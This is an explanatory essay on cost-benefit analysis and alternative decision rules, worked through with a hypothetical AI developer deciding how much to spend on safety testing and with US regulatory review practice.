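Higher sales are only partly a benefit to society, for the same reason that lost sales are only partly a cost. Suppose the developer's safety record brings in customers worth $30 million a year after the cost of serving them, and $20 million of this is business taken from equally good rivals. The remaining $10 million is a gain to society, along with anything the new customers get beyond the price they pay. Subtracting this $10 million lowers the net cost from $331 million to $321 million, and the break-even reduction for a $1 trillion harm from 0.033 to 0.032 percentage points.

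The developer has to avoid counting such gains twice. It has already excluded $40 million of fine-tuning from its account because customers would have paid for it, so it should also exclude the trust that this training earns. Trust can also offset some of the reduction in risk, because customers who see a better safety record may let the model control a power grid or move large sums of money without supervision, and each failure could then do more damage.

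## Objections to cost-benefit analysis and other rules for deciding

The developer's break-even calculation values lost sales, staff time and human deaths in dollars. Critics have objected to this for decades, and some of their objections are stronger for AI than for the pollution rules they had in mind. But a developer or government that gives up the method still needs a way to decide, and other decision rules have faults too.

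### Things that should not have a price

Kelman, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an essay from 1981, argued that regulators should not put dollar values on things like life and clean air. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Cost-benefit analysis judges an act only by whether its total benefits exceed its total costs.
2. Some acts are right or wrong whatever the totals. A police chief who frames an innocent man to deter thieves does wrong, even if the thefts he prevents would have caused more suffering than the man's imprisonment.
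3. Rules on health and safety often involve rights and duties of this kind.
4. Putting a price on something can also lower the value people see in it. Praise that someone has paid for is worth little.

Kelman doesn't treat rights as absolute. When they conflict, he wants officials to deliberate about how much each one matters, without first converting everything into money.

Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, attack the value of a statistical life. If a life has infinite value, they argue, then so does a one-in-a-million risk of losing it, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. By that reasoning no finite gain could justify any risk of death, yet anyone who drives across town to save $10 accepts a small one. Their stronger objection is that people want different things as citizens than as customers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students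 opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would have skied there if someone had built it. In the same way, a person may use a chatbot every day and still vote for strict limits on the company behind it, but her spending would reveal only her wish to use the chatbot.

In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies to Kelman, DeLong objected that talk of rights hides questions of degree. Suppose cleaner air would let one asthmatic stay in a city but make 1,000 workers lose their jobs. Now suppose it would let 1,000 asthmatics stay and make one worker lose his job. These choices are very different, morally as well as economically, but a right to clean air doesn't distinguish between them.

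The economist Robert Solow added that the cost of a good thing is whatever people must give up to get it, whether or not that is money. A hospital that chooses between more beds and more preventive treatment trades some lives against others. AI developers can face a similar choice. If a four-week delay for testing means that a model saves 77 fewer hospital patients, as in the earlier example, a developer that refuses to put a price on lives still has to decide whether to test.

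Kelman expected the reply that officials price lives anyway. If they spend $1 billion to save 100 people, they are "in effect" valuing each life at $10 million or more. He answers that they didn't use this number to decide, which may well be true. But if another programme could save a life for $1 million, moving $10 million to it would save ten people instead of one, and officials who never calculate the cost per life won't notice this.

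The objection is a good reason to rule out some acts without calculating their costs and benefits. No amount of revenue would justify knowingly helping a customer make a nerve agent, and Solow agrees that ethical principles can override a cost-benefit result. But most decisions about safety spending involve degrees of risk, and there the objection gives a developer little guidance on how many tests to buy.

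### Costs come with invoices

The cost of an audit is easier to quantify than its benefit, because a developer has a record of what it paid its auditors but can't observe a disaster that the audit prevented. If readers give more weight to numbers than to written descriptions, an assessment will be biased against safety even when every figure in it is correct.

Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Agencies fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. They put no number on the benefits of 47 rules or on the costs of 20. Agencies still did not quantify either costs or benefits for 11 of 30 major rules reviewed in fiscal year 2023, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026).

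Leaving benefits unvalued can do real damage. EPA's 2011 rule on mercury from power plants cost $9.6 billion, and the agency valued the benefits of reducing mercury itself at only about $5 million. It described other effects, such as memory loss and heart disease, without valuing them. It also expected much larger benefits from the soot that the same equipment would remove, but the Supreme Court left those aside. The Court ruled against EPA in 2015 because the agency had not considered costs before deciding to regulate. Masur and Posner think the 1,920 to 1 ratio of costs to benefits influenced the justices.

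Yet the agencies issued those 47 rules without a figure for benefits, so a missing figure doesn't always stop a rule. The sample leaves out rules that agencies abandoned, so we can't tell from it how often a missing figure does stop one.

Some economists have counted missing benefits as zero, partly to give agencies a reason to supply numbers. Masur and Posner reject this and would have agencies state an explicit guess, then check it against later evidence and revise it. Suppose officials guess that a new kind of test will reveal a serious flaw in 20% of models, and they give this guess as much weight as ten observations. If the test then reveals flaws in five of the next ten models, the revised estimate is:

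(2 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 35%

Updating estimates works for flaws, which evaluators find regularly, but much less well for the probability of a catastrophe, because there may never be an observation to update on. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein considers cost-benefit analysis difficult or perhaps impossible when officials can't assign probabilities. He has also defended break-even analysis as a partial solution when estimates of benefits are missing.

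Masur and Posner also distinguish two problems that people often confuse, which are predicting whether a rule will change what happens and valuing that change in money. In their example, a school replaces crisps with apples. The children may throw the apples away, and even if they eat them, it is hard to price the extra self-esteem of a thinner child. For AI catastrophes, the first problem is probably harder. Analysts can put a rough value on a trillion-dollar disaster, but they have very little evidence on whether another month of testing would prevent it.

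An explicit guess still seems better than a blank, provided that readers can see it is a guess. They should treat the cost figures with some suspicion too. Ashford (1981) warned in *Alternatives to Cost-Benefit Analysis in Regulatory Decisions* that costs are easier to express than benefits, but that this does not make them more certain.

### Who gains and who carries the risk

Suppose a developer earns an extra $100 million by skipping a test, and this exposes outsiders to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $600 billion disaster. The outsiders' expected loss is $60 million, so skipping the test has an expected net gain of $40 million. The test therefore looks like a waste of money, even though outsiders carry all of the risk of skipping it and get none of the gain.

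The usual defence is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here the developer could pay the outsiders $60 million and keep $40 million. But the analysis doesn't require the developer to pay, and after a disaster the developer might not have $600 billion to compensate them.

Whether people consent to a risk also matters. Heinzerling and Ackerman compare a day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking 20 litres of water with a certain level of arsenic, which all carry about the same risk of death, a little under one in a million. Most people would want the government to deal with the water first, because skiers choose their risk, unlike people whose water contains arsenic. Most possible victims of an AI disaster have not chosen their risk either.

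Solow replied that the standard textbooks already call for a separate judgement about who gains and who loses, and that this judgement can override the total. Some governments have included that judgement in the calculation itself. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 let agencies give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people. At the suggested weighting, a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median income. The Trump administration removed that option when it reinstated the 2003 version. Such weights wouldn't have solved the problem for AI, since the people at risk include the rich as well as the poor.

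A simpler remedy is to report each group's gains and losses before adding them up. In the example, readers would see a gain of $100 million for the developer and a loss of $60 million for everyone else, and could ask whether the developer should buy insurance or give up the profit. This answers most of the objection, but only if the people who decide look beyond the total.

### Estimates made to order

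An analyst has to choose a baseline, a discount rate, a value for each harm and a probability, and often works for someone who wants a particular answer. Small changes to several of these can reverse the result. Even honest analysts borrow numbers when they run short of time. Heinzerling and Ackerman report that in a study of arsenic in drinking water, EPA used the value of avoiding chronic bronchitis for nonfatal bladder cancer because nobody had estimated the value of avoiding that cancer.

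Defenders reply that people can challenge assumptions that are published. In its first term, the Trump administration supported its proposal for weaker car standards with an analysis that predicted fewer cars on the road if cars became cheaper. The law professors Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore compared this prediction to believing in a flat earth. The tenfold error in the published totals for California's privacy rules was easy to find because the hours, wages and discount rate were public.

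Three economists from the Federal Trade Commission, who like DeLong were replying to Kelman, argued that deciding by "deliberation" is worse than using cost-benefit analysis. They argued that it lets officials favour a special interest and say that the trade-off was too delicate to write down.

Cost-benefit analysis can be defended as open to scrutiny only to the extent that the figures behind it are disclosed. For AI, developers hold the figures that matter most, such as the sales they would lose to a delay. An assessment that accepted these figures without checking them would only appear open. A regulator could ask for the calculations behind each figure and give less weight to figures submitted without them.

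### Could an assessment stop an AI rule?

US agencies have to do a cost-benefit analysis for major rules, so opponents of an AI rule might use this requirement to block it. A researcher studied this possibility in a 2024 post on an online forum, expecting that the method might exaggerate the costs of regulating. The researcher became sceptical that it does, and thought cost-benefit requirements were unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule.

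| Who could use the analysis against a rule | What the 2024 study concluded |
|---|---|
| The agency writing the rule | Staff often treat the analysis as an afterthought, but the author couldn't judge how an agency would handle AI |
| Other agencies, lobbyists and politicians | They could attack the analysis at almost any stage; no estimate of how likely this is |
| OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules | Unlikely to block a rule the president wants; more able to weaken one if the analysis is detailed |
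| Courts | Unlikely to reject a rule over its analysis, though some judges are unpredictable |

About 6% of rules were withdrawn during OIRA's review, mostly for other reasons. Courts overturned about 30% of the rules that opponents challenged, but few of those cases were decided on the substance of the cost-benefit analysis. An agency mainly has to give a reason for each choice it makes. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a rule meant to help prevent financial crises even though the agency had put no figure on its benefits, because the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The ruling is encouraging for a rule against AI catastrophes, because the benefits of such a rule are at least as hard to measure.

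The study drew on published research and conversations with a few lawyers. Its author called their own understanding of the subject "rickety", and many of the claims rested on the views of two to four people.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The decision makes it riskier to regulate AI under a law that Congress wrote for something else. A court could reject such a rule without considering its costs. The decision doesn't directly affect how courts review cost-benefit analysis.

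The larger change is the January 2025 executive order that requires ten repeals for each new rule. Under the order as published in the Federal Register, the director of OMB limits the total cost of each agency's new rules from fiscal year 2026. An agency can't exceed its limit, or issue a rule missing from the government's published agenda, unless the law requires it or the director approves in writing. The order exempts rules on national security, and the director can exempt others. The national security exemption might cover a rule like the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for AI developers.

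The 2024 conclusion therefore still looks right for a rule the administration wants, but an administration that opposes a rule now has an easier way to stop it than disputing its benefits.

### A further $50 million of evaluation

The invented developer already spends $15 million on evaluating its model, and its safety team asks for another $50 million. The company's experts see a 10% chance that the extra tests would cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000, and a 90% chance that they would achieve nothing. The average reduction is 1 in 50,000, which is worth:

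$1 trillion / 50,000 = $20 million

Cost-benefit analysis says no, because the tests cost $30 million more than they are expected to save. Other rules can give a different answer.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Buy the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Cost, size of the harm, cut in its probability | No |
| Least cost for a fixed target | The target, and the cost and effect of each option | Only if nothing cheaper meets the target |
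| Gross disproportion | The same as cost-benefit analysis, plus a factor | Depends on the factor |
| Regulatory budget | The cost of new rules and the savings from repeals | Depends on the savings |
| Minimax regret | The possible outcomes, but not their probabilities | Yes |

#### Least cost for a fixed target

Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the goal as given and identifies the cheapest way to reach it. Suppose a law requires a developer's tests to find 90% of the flaws that outsiders have planted in a model. The present tests find 70%, and the $50 million programme would find 92%. If a $35 million programme would find 90%, the developer should buy that one. If it would find only 88%, the developer has to spend the $50 million.

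The rule doesn't require anyone to put a value on a disaster, and developers can compete to meet the target cheaply. Unlike a requirement to devote a fixed share of compute to safety, it also rewards a company that finds a more efficient test. But somebody still has to choose the 90% target, and the rule provides no way to judge whether going from 88% to 92% is worth $15 million. Tests that find planted flaws may also miss kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant.

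Comparisons of cost-effectiveness can also mislead by including measures nobody plans to take, which makes existing rules look more wasteful than they are. Heinzerling and Ackerman discuss a well-known study that put the cost of saving a year of life at anywhere from nothing to $99 billion. Related research concluded that the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same money on the cheapest measures. The $99 billion figure was for a pollution standard at 48 pulp mills, and the government had never proposed that standard.

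#### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, courts have read this to mean that an employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. One way to write the test is:

buy if cost < factor × benefit

No official factor covers every case. In evidence about the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

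The developer's tests cost 2.5 times their expected benefit. It could refuse them if the rule required spending up to 2 times the benefit, but would have to pay for them if the factor were 3 or 10. A factor above 1 partly allows for benefits that the analyst has missed. British law also requires the employer to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Placing that burden on the developer suits AI well, because the developer has most of the information.

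But the rule has every weakness of the benefit estimate it relies on. If the experts' estimate of $20 million is ten times too high or too low, the benefit could be $2 million or $200 million, and the choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 3 hardly matters. A high factor can also lead a company to spend heavily on one measure when the same money would reduce the risk more elsewhere.

#### Regulatory budgets

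A regulatory budget limits the total cost of an agency's rules, much as a spending budget limits its use of tax money. Suppose a rule would require the developer to buy the $50 million of tests, and the agency has $30 million left under its cap. The agency can't issue the rule unless it saves $20 million by repealing other rules or gets permission to exceed the cap. Because the cap counts only costs, this would be true even if the tests were certain to prevent a disaster.

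A regulatory budget forces agencies to look for old rules that cost more than they are worth, which they otherwise have little reason to do. But it may lead them to reject good rules, repeal useful ones or overstate their savings. A cap on costs also favours rules that turn existing practice into law, because their incremental cost is low.

The ratio reported in the first results of the ten-for-one order depends heavily on which actions are counted. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulatory actions, a ratio of 129 to 1, and puts the savings at $211.8 billion. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) points out that the 646 include every kind of deregulatory action, while the five exclude minor new rules. Of the 646 actions, 428 withdrew or changed guidance and similar documents.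 Counting only changes to the federal rulebook gives a ratio of 43 to 1, and many of those changes deleted rules that were already obsolete.

The Treasury claimed $128.6 billion of the savings without repealing any regulations. It mostly withdrew old tax guidance, some of it about laws that Congress had repealed years before. Withdrawing guidance that no longer applied seems unlikely to save companies billions. The government hasn't published the calculations for each action, so outsiders can't check the total. A separate count, American Action Forum's *2025* (2026), found net savings of $129.7 billion for the calendar year, most of it from two actions.

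The fall in new rules is more convincing. Economically significant final rules fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, although 2024 was unusually busy because outgoing administrations tend to finish rules before they leave.

By the summer of 2026 the headline ratio had shrunk. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from a free-market think tank that supports deregulation, counted 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory actions among recently completed rules with large economic effects, or about two to one. It concluded that the administration had "yet to demonstrate the full ten-for-one accounting". Smaller actions also count towards the ten, so this doesn't prove that agencies missed the target. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* (2026) noted that the White House was putting less emphasis on the ten-for-one campaign.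 But repeals have continued, and the 2026 regulatory plan contained 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 the year before, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026).

An earlier version of the policy, which required two repeals for each new rule, seems to have changed less than its supporters hoped. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at nine deregulatory actions from President Trump's first term, and officials said that eight would probably have happened anyway. But the Coast Guard told the GAO that it had put off 13 projects. A new AI rule could easily be delayed in the same way.

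#### Minimax regret

An option's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It doesn't need probability estimates, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts them.

| | The tests would have prevented nothing | The tests would have prevented a $1 trillion disaster |
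|---|---|---|
| Regret if the developer buys | $50 million | $0 |
| Regret if it doesn't | $0 | $999,950 million |

The largest regret from buying is $50 million, so under this rule the developer should buy. The same holds for any measure that would prevent a harm of size H and costs less than H/2. The developer would have to pay up to $500 billion for the tests, even if the chance of a disaster were one in a billion.

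The answer also depends on which outcomes someone thinks to list. Suppose the tests might delay a model that would have stopped a $2 trillion pandemic. Buying the tests could then lead to the largest regret, so under the rule, they should not be bought.

A stranger fault is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. If the disaster would cost only $110 million, the largest regret is $50 million from buying the tests and $60 million from not buying them, so the developer buys. Suppose the developer could also scrap its present tests, which would save $15 million if the model is safe but lead to a $1 billion disaster if it isn't. The best result with a safe model is now $15 million better, so the largest regret from buying rises to $65 million, while the largest regret from not buying stays at $60 million. The developer no longer buys the extra tests, although it would never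 consider scrapping the old ones.

Minimax regret is most useful for finding out which outcomes people are worried about. If it is used to set a budget, whoever can imagine the worst outcome has far too much influence over the amount.

### The developer's pilot

The developer doesn't have to decide on the whole $50 million at once. If the tests are as good as the experts hope, they are worth $200 million, or $150 million more than they cost. A trial that revealed this for certain would let the company buy them only in that case:

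10% × $150 million = $15 million

The trial would be worth up to $15 million, even though buying the full programme now would lose $30 million on average. A real trial would not be perfectly reliable, because it could measure whether the new tests find flaws that the old ones miss, but not whether those flaws would have led to a disaster. If it recognised a good programme only half the time, and never mistook a useless one for a good one, it would still be worth $7.5 million.

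The company runs a $5 million trial and includes that cost in its account. It leaves out the $50 million until it has the results.
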